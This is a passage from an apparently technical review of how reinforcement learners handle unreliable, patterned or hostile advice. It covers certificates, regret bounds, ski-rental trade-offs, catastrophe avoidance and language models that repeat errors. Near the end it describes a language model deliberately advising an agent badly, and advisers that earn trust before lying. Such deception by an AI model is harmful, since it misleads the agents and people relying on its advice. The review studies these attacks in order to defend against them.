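Always asking hurt performance because the adviser's poor actions replaced those of a learner that was improving. A larger adviser, with 7 billion parameters, did not help, and always asking it scored 0.057 on GoToObj. Selective asking with the margin beat never asking by 0.029 (95 per cent interval ±0.016) and asked about 2 per cent as many questions as always asking. With the larger adviser, the gain was 0.030. On GoToLocal, selective asking brought no gain with either adviser. All these returns are low on a scale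 that runs to about 1, so the learners were still early in training.

Asking when uncertain did slightly worse than never asking on both tasks. In an earlier experiment with different settings, an agent using the same kind of rule asked at almost every step of GoToObj and scored 0.071, against 0.188 for never asking. A beginner is uncertain almost everywhere, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to where advice would help. Uncertainty is a more informative signal for Monteiro and colleagues' policies, which had finished training before they asked anything.

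Shihab and colleagues tested whether the gain on GoToObj came from when the learner asked or from how many questions it asked. They compared the selective learner with learners that asked equally often, either at random moments or at the start of training. With the smaller adviser, selective asking scored 0.116 in this experiment and random timing scored 0.097. With the larger adviser, there was no clear difference between the two. The learner that asked early matched the selective one within the margin of error in every comparison, and it beat never asking on GoToObj. The experiments therefore do not show that selective timing works better than asking early on a fixed schedule.

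The rule may still be useful for deciding how many questions to ask. With the smaller adviser, the best fixed number of early questions varied between 50 and 150 across five BabyAI tasks. The selective learner came close to the best schedule's returns without being tuned for each task. Raising the penalty per question also reduced the number of questions as intended, from about four per run on GoToObj with no penalty to none at a penalty of 0.05. But the learner kept asking when advice was useless, with about 60 questions on GoToLocal and about 90 on a separate task it had already solved.

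When the researchers extended GoToObj to 500 runs, the selective learner led early, but its advantage had shrunk to 0.016 ± 0.022 by the end. The exploration period was also longer, so this experiment does not simply continue the first. Still, the result suggests that advice gave the learner a head start and that the unadvised learner largely caught up.

### The price of checking

Shihab and colleagues tested whether the certificate protects a learner from bad advice by replacing half of the adviser's valid answers with plausible wrong actions. The certificate let through about 65% of the correct answers and about 47% of the corrupted ones. With the certificate switched off, the learner followed every answer, and its return was higher by 0.022 ± 0.022 on GoToObj and 0.026 ± 0.015 on GoToLocal.

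Out of 100 answers, half of them corrupted, the learner with the certificate followed about 33 correct and 24 corrupted ones. The share of correct answers among those it followed rose only from 50 to 58 per cent. It missed about 17 correct answers and avoided about 26 corrupted ones. Its return still fell, so a correct answer must have raised the return, on average, by at least one and a half times as much as a corrupted one lowered it.

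This is plausible in a small grid, where a wrong turn usually wastes a step or two and a beginner who rejects bad advice often makes a move that is no better. A good answer, on the other hand, can bring the beginner closer to an object it would not otherwise reach. In the corridors with a pit, one wrong answer could do more harm than many right ones would do good, so the same certificate would be well worth requiring.

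The selective learner also asked only about one question per run in the main experiment, so a bad answer could affect only a small part of its behaviour, even if it obeyed every answer. The learner that always asked obeyed about 57 answers per run. Most of the protection on BabyAI therefore seems to have come from asking rarely. When the advice was not corrupted, the certificate made no measurable difference to the return.

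The researchers then varied the tolerance ε and the share of corrupted answers on GoToObj, with 10 repetitions of each setting. At ε = 0.05, no advised action could pass, so the learner never asked. With half of the answers corrupted, the certificate accepted none of the corrupted ones at ε = 0.1, 47 per cent at 0.25 and 72 per cent at 0.5. No tolerance produced a reliable gain. Even when every answer was wrong, rejecting more did not clearly help, which again suggests that most wrong answers did little harm.

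A simulated adviser that repeated its mistakes gave a similar result. About 88 per cent of its answers were wrong, and the certificate reduced the share of all answers that were both wrong and followed from 88 to 23 per cent. The learner's return hardly changed, from 0.361 to 0.368. The published shares imply that the certificate let through about 26 per cent of the wrong answers and 33 per cent of the right ones, so it rejected most of the advice but was not much more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one.

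In another simulated test, a cruder check let the learner reuse a stored answer whenever it was confident about the action's value. This check accepted every wrong answer, while the certificate accepted 18 per cent of them. A learner can be quite sure that an action is bad, so it has to compare the action with the alternatives as well as know its value precisely.

### Guarantees that the experiments could not use

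Shihab and colleagues prove that, if the estimated value of a question is always within β of the truth, the learner never buys an answer worth less than its price. On BabyAI, their proof requires a margin of about 2.14. The return there cannot exceed about 1, so no answer could be worth that much, and a learner with this margin never asks and behaves exactly like an unadvised one.

The learner in the table used a margin of about 0.002, which the researchers set from simulations and the proof does not cover. They later checked the margin against a target of being large enough in 90 per cent of cases. It was large enough in 81 per cent of all cases, but in only 47 per cent of those where the question's estimated value was positive. A separate margin for those cases raised that figure to 85 per cent and made no detectable difference to the return.

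The certificate has a similar problem. Its guarantee holds only if the bounds contain the true values, and a group of neural estimators only approximates such bounds. Early in training, the estimators can agree on a wrong value, and the learner will then confidently reject good advice or accept bad advice that matches its mistake.

Checking actions one at a time also does not control what the learner learns, because advice changes which states it visits and therefore the experience it learns from. On a simple chain of states, Shihab and colleagues measured the loss from the learner's own choices, excluding the steps where it followed advice. Without advice, this loss grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.72, so the learner made fewer costly mistakes over time. With checked advice, the power was 0.975, so the learner's own choices showed almost no improvement, although the final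 returns were nearly the same.

The method worked much as intended on a small combination-lock puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the exact value of each question. The learner gained 0.027 ± 0.007 over one that never asked, or 47 per cent of the gain available from perfect advice. It asked about once every eight runs, while a learner that always took advice asked almost eight times per run. The certificate did not distinguish between answers on this puzzle, so the gain came from choosing when to ask. On BabyAI, the learner had to choose when to ask using rough estimates from a few dozen runs.

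## Whether recovering in the end is enough

Potential-based shaping and PIES guarantee that bad advice cannot change which policy is best, so the learner can still find that policy eventually. The execution certificate limits how much reward the learner gives up each time it follows a suggestion. Researchers disagree about which of these guarantees matters more. If the learner will run for a long time and its mistakes do little damage, losses early in training hardly matter. If one mistake can wreck a robot, the robot may never get the chance to learn the best policy.

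### Break-even reliability

Let g be the reward a learner gains by following a right suggestion instead of its own judgement, and h the reward it loses by following a wrong one. If the suggestion is right with probability p, following it brings pg − (1 − p)h on average. This is positive when

p > h / (g + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. At the junction, a learner that knows only the near exit can collect 4.85 by taking it, and following a correct tip yields 8.18, so g is 8.18 − 4.85 = 3.33. h depends on what lies in the wrong corridor.

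| The wrong corridor | h | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A wall that the learner can see after one step, so it turns back and takes the near exit | 0.10 | 3% |
| A wall that it can see only at the end | 4.85 | 59% |
| A pit at the end, with a penalty of 1,000 | 823 | 99.6% |

An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time is well worth following in the first two cases. In the pit case, following that adviser loses about 79 per suggestion on average.

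The break-even reliability also changes as the learner improves. Once the learner can find the far exit unaided, correct advice gains it nothing, so obeying a fallible adviser there is not worthwhile. This is a good reason to phase advice out. A beginner loses little by following a wrong suggestion, because its own moves are poor. In the BabyAI test where Shihab and colleagues corrupted half of the answers, the results imply a break-even reliability of at most about 40 per cent, so obeying every answer was worthwhile.

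### Students of bad teachers

Zhan and colleagues argue that recovery is possible but takes extra training. In their experiments, ten advisers vote on an action for each state, and the majority's choice becomes the advice. Training has ten rounds of 200 steps. In each round, the learner follows a mixture of the advice and its own policy, then recomputes its policy from its records with an existing algorithm, REGAL.C. The weight on the advice, β, starts at 0.5 and halves every round, so the advice controls about 200 of the 2,000 steps.

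Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most proportional to

(1 − β + ρβ) × H × S × √(A T log(AT/δ))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is again the adviser's regret divided by that of REGAL.C. H is a limit the designer must supply on how much the learner's long-run total can depend on where it starts. If the first factor stays fixed, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, because the bound grows only a little faster than the square root of T. If bad advice raises that factor to 1.5, the learner needs about 2.25 times as many steps to reach the same average loss.

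The theorem is less informative about bad advisers than it looks. An adviser who never improves loses about the same amount on every step, so its regret grows in proportion to T, while the bound for REGAL.C grows roughly with √T. Their ratio, ρ, therefore rises as training goes on, and with a fixed β the bound would not guarantee recovery. Shrinking the weight avoids this, but the theorem then sets β to the smallest weight used in any round. This is cautious for a good adviser, because it understates the help, but it also understates the harm from a bad adviser, which is greatest when the weight is largest. In the experiments the smallest weight is about 0.001, so an adviser with ρ = 2 would raise the bound by 0.1 per cent. The same adviser would raise the loss in the first round by 50 per cent, according to the paper's breakdown of regret.

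The experiments, on a combination lock, a grid with four rooms and a block-moving puzzle, support the practical claim better. Learners whose advisers suggested random actions, or always the worst one, collected less reward than an unadvised learner on all three tasks, but Zhan and colleagues report that these learners still reached optimal behaviour. In the same experiments, an earlier method by Azar and colleagues, which chooses among the advisers' policies and cannot improve on them, learned nothing when the advisers were very poor.

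The theorem covers only environments in which the learner can reach any state from any other, except for states that it passes through and never sees again.

### Hostile advisers in the pool

A majority vote fails if most of the advisers are hostile. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, described an algorithm, EXP4, that needs only one good adviser in the pool. They placed no restrictions on how the advisers produce their advice. The setting is a bandit problem in which the learner chooses among K actions in each of T rounds and receives a reward between 0 and 1:

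1. Each adviser gives a probability for every action. EXP4 averages these probabilities, using a weight for each adviser, and mixes in a small share of random choice.
2. It draws an action from the result and observes the reward for that action only.
3. It divides the reward by the probability with which it drew the action. A reward of 1 from an action with probability 0.2 counts as 5, which makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not try that action.
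4. It credits each adviser according to how strongly that adviser recommended the action, and raises the adviser's weight exponentially with the credit.

With N advisers, K actions, T rounds and the right amount of random choice, the learner's expected total falls short of the best adviser's by at most about 2.63 √(T K ln N). For three actions, ten advisers and 10,000 rounds, that is about 690, or 7 per cent of the highest possible total. With 1,000 advisers, the limit rises only to about 1,200, even if 999 of them are liars. The limit also holds if an adviser tells the truth for 9,000 rounds to earn trust and then starts lying.

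EXP4's guarantee compares the learner with the best single adviser, so it is worth little if all the advisers are bad. Auer and colleagues require the pool to include an adviser who recommends every action equally, so the learner does at worst slightly less well than random guessing. If one adviser is reliable in half of the situations and another in the rest, EXP4 is guaranteed only to come close to whichever is better overall. The designer could add an artificial adviser for every way of dividing the situations between the two. With 41 situations, that makes 2⁴¹ advisers. The logarithm of that number is only 28, but the algorithm would have to store about two trillion weights.

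The guarantee also weakens as the worst possible loss grows. If rewards run from −1,000 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, rescaling them multiplies the limit by 1,010. A limit of 690 then becomes about 700,000, which allows nearly 700 falls into the pit.

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice does not affect which actions are available next. In a task with states, a hostile adviser could lead the learner to a state where no action gives any reward. Following an honest adviser from there would give no reward either, so regret measured round by round would stop growing.

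### The price of protection

Another branch of theory, called algorithms with predictions, measures how much a decision-maker must give up when advice is right to limit the damage when it is wrong. The standard example is ski rental, in which a skier can rent skis for 1 per day or buy them for b, without knowing how long the season will last. Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight.

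*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) adds a prediction of the season's length. A skier who trusts it buys on the first day if the prediction is b or more, and otherwise rents throughout. This gives the lowest possible cost when the prediction is right. But if the prediction is below b and the season is long, there is no limit to how much the skier could spend on rent.

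To limit the loss from a wrong prediction, a skier deciding whether to rent or buy skis can choose a number λ between 0 and 1. If the predicted season is long, the skier buys on day λb, where b is the price of skis divided by the daily rent. If it is short, the skier buys on day b/λ. The total cost is then at most 1 + λ times the best possible when the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times when it is wrong.

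If the prediction is a long season, the skier rents until day λb and then buys, for a total of at most b + λb. If the season really is long, the best choice was to buy at once for b, so the ratio of the skier's cost to the best possible cost is at most 1 + λ. The worst case is a season that ends on day λb, just after the purchase. Renting throughout would have cost λb, so the ratio is (b + λb)/λb, or 1 + 1/λ. If the prediction is a short season and it is right, the skier rents throughout, which is optimal. If it is wrong, the skier pays up to b/λ in rent and then b for the skis, when buying at once would have cost b, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ.

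With b = 100, the choices look like this:

| λ | Buys on day, if the prediction is long | Buys on day, if it is short | Cost ratio if right, at most | Cost ratio if wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Researchers in this field call the cost ratio for a right prediction "consistency" (unrelated to feedback consistency) and the ratio for a wrong prediction "robustness". According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), Wei and Zhang proved in 2020 that nobody can improve one of these figures without making the other worse. Their proof must apply only to rules without randomness, because Kumar and colleagues' randomised version does better. For a large b and λ = 0.5, its limits are about 1.27 for consistency and 2.54 for robustness.

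The designer still has to choose λ, and the best choice depends on how reliable the adviser is. If the prediction is right with probability p and as harmful as possible otherwise, the average of the two limits, weighted by those probabilities, is lowest at λ = √((1 − p)/p). That gives 0.5 for an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time and about 0.1 for one who is right 99 per cent. At 50 per cent, λ is 1 and the skier ignores the prediction. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* describes earlier work by Benomar and Perchet that similarly chose λ from the probability that the prediction falls on the correct side of b.

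Some advice needs no such compromise. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) lets the guarantee depend on the prediction received. If the predicted season is short, the skier can rent until day b and then buy. This costs nothing extra when the prediction is right and at most about twice the best choice when it is wrong. If the predicted season is very long, the limits are still 1 + λ times the best choice when the prediction is right and 1 + 1/λ times when it is wrong. The cases differ because a skier who rents can still buy later, but money spent on buying early cannot be recovered.

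Richer predictions do not remove the problem. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026), the prediction is a probability distribution over season lengths. The extra cost is on the order of √b when the distribution is right and b log b when it is arbitrarily wrong, where b is the price of buying skis. The paper proves that any algorithm at least as good in the first case must be at least as bad in the second.

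### The same trade-off in reinforcement learning

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, proved a similar result for learners whose adviser predicts the value of every action in advance. The dangerous error is underrating the best action, as the false warning about the far corridor did. Suppose the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, and the adviser predicts every value correctly except that of the best action, which it puts far too low. A learner that trusts the predictions takes the second-best action every time, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

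Golowich and Moitra's repair is to spend the first λT steps exploring, always choosing the action with the highest plausible value. The learner then has a lower limit on what the best action is worth, and it raises the prediction to that limit. For a single repeated choice among A actions, and ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most about √(TA/λ) however bad the predictions are. If the adviser does not underrate the best action, it is at most about

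√(λAT) + √(GT)

where G is the number of poor actions that the adviser rates at least as highly as the best action deserves. Compared with a λ close to 1, λ = 0.01 makes the first term ten times smaller and the limit for bad predictions ten times larger. By the square-root rule, a learner with bad predictions might then need a hundred times as many steps to bring its average loss down to the same level.

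The full result, for tasks with many states, has the same form and assumes that the learner starts afresh after every run. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies a single run without restarts. Its method combines an untrusted adviser with a trusted baseline policy whose worst case is known. If the adviser only suggests actions, the designer must fix the degree of trust beforehand, and any improvement under good advice makes performance worse under bad advice. If the adviser also reveals its estimated value for each action, the method can adjust its trust as it goes. Over a long run, its performance then approaches that of the adviser or the baseline, whichever is better. The proof requires that disturbances fade under the baseline policy, so that the system returns close to where it would have been. It therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, such as stepping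 into a pit.

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers a player who repeatedly meets an opponent that is also learning. No method, however much it trusts the advice, can guarantee for every game and every such opponent both a nearly ideal payoff when the advice is accurate and low regret when it is inaccurate.

### Harm that no later learning can undo

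A learner with a hundred runs left can reasonably follow a tip that has one chance in seventy of being right, but only because a wrong tip wastes a single run. If the wrong corridor ends in a pit with no exit, a wrong tip also loses the learner all its remaining runs. The break-even reliability then goes back up to 59 per cent, however many runs remain.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show the difficulty with an example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward for ever, and a learner without outside information cannot tell which is which. They object to definitions of success that compare the learner with the best policy only from the states the learner has reached. By that measure, a learner in Hell does perfectly, because nothing it could do there would be better.

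Low average regret is not enough either. Suppose the chance of catastrophe on each of T steps is 1/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Over 10,000 steps, the chance is 1 per cent per step, and the agent is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each step and require the total risk, compared with that of an adviser, to go to zero as T grows.

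"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, a learner that doesn't keep asking its adviser will almost certainly run into catastrophe. But if the adviser's policy belongs to a class that the learner could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the learner can ask less and less often while its extra risk goes to zero. To do so, it needs to know that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, and it asks when a situation is unfamiliar.

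The 2025 paper extends this to a learner that also collects reward, never restarts and may never see the same state twice. Its regret per step goes to zero, but slowly. With n features describing each state, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten features and a million steps, the bound is more than half the number of steps, ignoring constants.

In both papers, regret is the gap between the learner's performance and its adviser's, so a learner that follows its adviser into the pit has no regret. The guarantees protect the learner from its own ignorance, but not from an adviser that is wrong about what is safe. According to Plaut and colleagues, an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) comes closer to tolerating bad advice. The learner can eventually reach optimal reward with an adviser that is often wrong, provided that the adviser sometimes takes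 the best action and takes only safe ones, so that its mistakes can always be undone.

A learner without such an adviser can test a warning about a trap only by risking the harm. Unless it has another source of information, it must either obey some false warnings forever or eventually ignore a true one.

### Reporting the loss on the way

Part of this disagreement is about values, since a designer working in a simulator and one with a single expensive robot will weigh the same losses differently. Experiments could help both by reporting the worst loss and the time to recover alongside the final score. A final score alone would hide the collapse of Kadkol and Wong's copying learners. The collapse wasted computing time in a simulator, but a robot would have spent hundreds of thousands of steps failing.

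The worst loss should be measured as the gap to an unadvised learner at the same point in training, on a task the unadvised learner can solve. Individual runs matter too, because an average can hide a failure. Four runs that score 0.9 and one that scores 0 have the same average as five runs that score 0.72, but only the first set contains a failure, which might have been a fall into a pit.

Researchers could also estimate g and h directly by copying the simulator's state, as Shihab and colleagues did, and comparing what happens after right advice, wrong advice and no advice. A designer could then work out the break-even reliability for the task and check whether the adviser meets it. None of the experiments described so far used a task where one mistake could end learning permanently, so the evidence that learners recover from bad advice comes only from tasks where recovery was always possible.

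## Whether mistakes are random, patterned or deliberate

Break-even reliability is how often an adviser must be right. But two advisers who are right equally often can affect a learner very differently, depending on how each adviser's mistakes are related to one another.

If an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are random, a learner that asks the same question fifteen times and follows the majority of the answers will be right 99.6 per cent of the time. But if the adviser is always right in 80 per cent of situations and always wrong in the others, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time however often the learner asks. Asking again only makes the learner more confident, even where the adviser is wrong. An adviser who wants the learner to fail can choose the situations in which to be wrong, and change them when the learner changes its defences.

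Advise, a policy shaping method, improves with repeated advice if the errors are independent, as it assumes, and gets worse if they are patterned. Methods that compare advice with reward do not need independent errors, but the learner must have some experience of the situation. If the adviser is hostile, the learner also needs a limit on the adviser's influence that stays in place however good the adviser's record is.

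### A cleaning robot and its advisers

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, tested advisers on a simulated robot that wipes a table. A sponge lies at a home position, and a cup stands on the left or right half of the table. The robot has to move the cup before it can wipe the half it stands on. It has seven actions: pick up, put down, move its hand home, move it left, move it right, wipe, and abort. The 53 states record what the hand holds, where the hand and the cup are, and which halves are clean. The robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for a blunder such as wiping where the cup stands, which ends the run, and −0.01 for every other step.

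Two routes lead to a clean table, one through 23 states and the other through 31. To find good advisers, the researchers trained 100 learners without advice for 3,000 runs each. Some learners nearly always took the short route, some nearly always took the long one, and others used both about equally. The researchers picked one adviser from each group.

| Adviser | Average reward per run | Average visits to each state | Standard deviation of visits |
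|---|---|---|---|
| Short-route specialist | 0.111 | 1,121 | 1,571 |
| Long-route specialist | −0.178 | 1,561 | 1,629 |
| Generalist | −0.004 | 1,308 | 948 |

The short-route specialist and the generalist then each advised 100 new learners on a quarter of their steps. The specialist had earned far more reward than the generalist, but its learners did only slightly better than unadvised ones, and most of their lead was gone after about 400 runs. The generalist's learners improved faster and reached a higher reward.

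The specialist was a poor adviser because it had never visited some of the states on the other route, so its action values there were still the initial random numbers. If it recommended the action with the highest value, it would give the same arbitrary suggestion in each of those states every time. Beginners often reach those states because they do not yet know either route well. The specialist's feedback consistency, C, would look excellent if measured on its own runs, but its mistakes would form a pattern in the places where learners needed help.

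Cruz and colleagues recommend choosing the adviser whose visits to each state have the smallest standard deviation. The standard deviation is also small for a learner that fails early in most runs, because it visits every state rarely. Dividing by the average number of visits would correct for this, and the generalist still comes out best, at 0.72 against 1.04 and 1.40. But the comparison is based on one specialist and one generalist, so some of the difference may be specific to those two agents.

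The researchers also varied C and the learner's obedience, which is the probability that it follows a suggestion instead of choosing for itself. With advice on a quarter of steps, they found the following:

- At C = 1, learners did much better than unadvised ones, even if they followed only a quarter of the suggestions.
- At C = 0.95, they did about as well as with perfect advice.
- At C = 0.8, they did about as well as with no advice, and 0.75 brought no significant gain either.
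- At lower values of C, learners that followed a quarter of the suggestions did much better than those that followed all of them.

Giving advice more often hardly helped, and at C = 0.75 it slightly reduced the reward.

The results change quickly between 0.8 and 0.95 because many wrong actions in this task end the run. Cleaning the table takes at least 13 actions. If an obedient learner gets advice on a quarter of its steps and C is 0.8, 5 per cent of its actions follow wrong advice, and about half of 13-step runs contain at least one such action. At C = 0.95, only about 15 per cent of runs do. The break-even reliability for this task is therefore near 0.8, far higher than in the BabyAI grids.

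Lowering obedience is a crude defence because a learner that ignores three suggestions in four discards good and bad advice in the same proportion. Cruz and colleagues suggest that future learners could adjust their obedience to what they already know about each state. Their results don't show how much the learners had learned, because the adviser seems to have kept advising while the researchers measured the reward. A fully obedient learner with constant perfect advice would score well even if it had learned nothing.

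### Advice that is right only for the adviser

An adviser can know its own best action in every state and still mislead a learner. Advisers usually recommend the action they estimate to have the highest value. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that these estimates assume that whoever takes the action will go on behaving like the adviser, which a learner that gets advice only occasionally will not do.

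At the junction, the step towards the far exit is worth 8.18 to an adviser who will walk all the way. Suppose a cautious learner takes that step, gets no further advice, turns back after ten steps and leaves by the near exit. It arrives 20 steps late and collects 3.97 instead of 4.85, so following truthful advice reduced its reward by 18 per cent.

Fachantidis and colleagues measured this effect in Pac-Man. They trained five advisers with Q-learning, using discount factors (γ) from 0.05 to 0.999, and a sixth with R-learning. R-learning does not discount future rewards and values an action by how far the rewards that follow exceed the long-run average. Each adviser trained for 1,000 games, then gave new learners one suggestion every four steps, up to 1,000 suggestions. The learners had discount factors over the same range, and the researchers ran 30 trials for each pairing.

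The best player, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, averaged 3,634 points alone but was not the best adviser. The R-learning agent was the weakest player, with 2,493 points, yet its advice improved every type of learner. It was almost as good an adviser as the agent with γ = 0.999, which averaged 2,608 points. Matching the adviser to the learner did not reliably help, and learners with γ = 0.2 did significantly worse with a γ = 0.2 adviser than with no advice.

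The two best advisers had the steadiest scores, with a standard deviation of 28 per cent of the average, against 33 to 48 per cent for the others. A steadier policy may depend less on every later action being right, which would make its suggestions safer for a learner that soon acts on its own. The researchers then trained 30 advisers with identical settings. Steadier advisers tended to have better learners, but the rank correlation between score variation and learner performance was only −0.3. Learner performance had a correlation of 0.3 with the adviser's average score, which just missed statistical significance, so this experiment hardly separates steadiness from skill.

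Correct advice can also look wrong when the adviser sees more than the learner. Suppose the adviser correctly recommends "left" in one state and "right" in another, but the learner cannot tell the two states apart. Whichever action the learner prefers, about half of the advice will contradict it. A learner that estimates the adviser's reliability would then put C near 0.5, although the adviser never made a mistake. Fachantidis and colleagues argue that a designer should judge advice by how quickly the learner reaches the best policy it can follow given what it perceives.

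### A learner trained to follow advice

In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) first taught a learner what a coach's advice meant by giving it extra reward for following the advice on simple practice tasks. The coach then guided it through a new task, and a second policy learned to copy the resulting behaviour without seeing the advice. In a maze, this method needed about an eighth as much supervision as learning from demonstrations, including the supervision used in practice.

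In most of the simulated experiments, the coach never made a mistake. To test the effect of errors, the researchers used a scripted coach that planned a path through the maze and gave the learner the next point to head for. They replaced a share of these points with points from neighbouring squares, and each wrong point stayed in place for as long as the learner would take to reach the next one. Heavy noise significantly reduced the final policy's success rate.

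The training method helps explain the damage. Following advice had always helped during practice, and the errors began only when the learner was being coached on the new task, so it had no chance to learn beforehand that the coach could be wrong. The final policy learned by copying, with no reward to correct what it copied. Each mistake also sent the learner to the wrong place for more than a single step.

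Watkins and colleagues say that their noise may be unrealistically bad, because a real coach would notice the learner failing to reach a point and correct the instruction. It is plausible that a coach would correct a slip, but one who misunderstands the maze would repeat the mistake. The researchers did not test whether a few wrong instructions during practice would make the learner more cautious.

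### Advisers who disagree

When several advisers disagree, some may be wrong, or they may want different things. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that learned from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, proposing a topic of conversation or staying silent. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions.

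The designers expected a few users to give most of the feedback and did not want them to determine Cobot's behaviour for everyone. They therefore kept separate estimates for each user and mixed the policies learned from whichever users were present. Cobot learned to match users' preferences when these were clear, and its behaviour changed noticeably when the users who had trained it most were in the room.

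Cobot's average reward still fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues think that users became bored with actions they had once liked, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. A method that judged advisers by whether their feedback matched earlier rewards would have treated bored users as unreliable. Some feedback really was mistaken, because users sometimes rewarded Cobot for replies unrelated to the learned actions.

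Mixing policies is a reasonable way to handle differences in taste, but it makes less sense when advisers disagree about facts. A learner that mixes two opinions about which corridor has an exit will keep entering the wrong one. Mixing can also fail when both advisers give good advice. If one always directs the learner to the near exit and the other to the far exit, following either would get it out, but switching between them at every step could leave it pacing back and forth forever.

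Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues (2019), in *AC-Teach*, call such advisers contradictory because following one can undo progress made by following another. Their method also allows for advisers who know only part of the task, and for groups of advisers who could not finish it together. At each step, every adviser and the learner's own policy propose an action. A single network estimates the value of each proposal, and randomly switching off some of its units gives a range of estimates. The learner picks the proposal that rates highest in one random draw from these estimates, so it sometimes tries actions whose value is uncertain. To avoid moving back and forth between sources, it keeps following the same one until it is confident that switching would bring more reward.

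The network rates actions without regard to who proposed them. An adviser's mistakes in one part of the task therefore do not count against its good advice elsewhere, which helps when errors are patterned. But the network also ignores an adviser's record of lying when it rates the next lie. Kurenkov and colleagues tested AC-Teach on three tasks: following a path, picking up and placing an object, and sweeping a cube with a hook. They found that it needed much less experience than the methods they compared it with. Their advisers were limited or contradictory, but none was trying to do harm.

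### Advisers who want the learner to fail

*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020), a review of learning with outside help, notes that a learner with several advisers may have to judge their reliability state by state and, in the extreme case, recognise and ignore deliberately malicious ones. In *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ye and colleagues tested a way to deal with such advisers. Several agents learned at the same time and advised one another, and some gave false advice to hurt the others' learning. The researchers limited the damage with differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data, which adds noise to a calculation so that no single contribution can change the result much.

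An example shows why such a limit helps. Three honest advisers each label the best action "right" once, and a hostile adviser labels it "wrong" twenty times. If the learner assumes C = 0.8 and counts every label, the odds against the best action are about 17 billion to one. If it counts only one label from each adviser, the odds are 16 to one in favour. The limit also restricts an honest adviser who knows more than the others, and it fails if hostile advisers are in the majority or one person can pose as several advisers.

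A deliberate liar can exploit a learner that estimates reliability from an adviser's record. If the learner starts with no opinion about C and sees 99 correct suggestions, a standard estimate of C is 100/101, and the adviser's next label multiplies the odds by 100. One lie would then reduce a learner's confidence in the right action from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. The adviser can gain this influence by being honest when little is at stake, then lie about an important decision, so the designer should limit the weight of any one label most strictly where a mistake would do the most harm. The execution certificate ignores the adviser's record, so honesty elsewhere does not help a lie to pass.

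The malicious adviser in *Under the Influence* is closer to a real opponent than one that suggests bad actions at random moments. It was a language model that received the best solution and the same information about the state as the agent it advised. In a task of finding a download through a series of web pages, it also saw the agent's recent decisions, so it could change its message when the agent did not follow its advice. It tried to turn the agent away from the best choice or towards the worst one. Because it had this aim at every move, the experiment did not test an adviser that stays honest for a long time so that it will be believed later.

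### Language models that repeat their mistakes

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how often a language model repeats a mistake when asked again. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and counted the error as repeated only if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore right more often, but asking it again will expose a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

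A method that looks for disagreement between a model's answers detected varying errors well, scoring 0.88 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On repeated errors it scored 0.46. The low score follows partly from the definition, because an error counted as repeated only if the samples agreed. But detectors trained on the model's internal activity also did worse on these errors. Comparing answers with a different model was more useful, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated one.

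Many current models reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, sampled eight answers to each question, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. On a benchmark with ten options per question, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77 for the larger model. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would be 0.11.

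An adviser repeating its answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is right when its mistakes are patterned than when they are random. Suppose an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and gives the same answer twice. If its errors are random and spread evenly over nine wrong options, that answer is right 99 per cent of the time. If the adviser is instead always right on 80 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest, and its wrong answers match 77 per cent of the time, the repeated answer is right only 84 per cent of the time.

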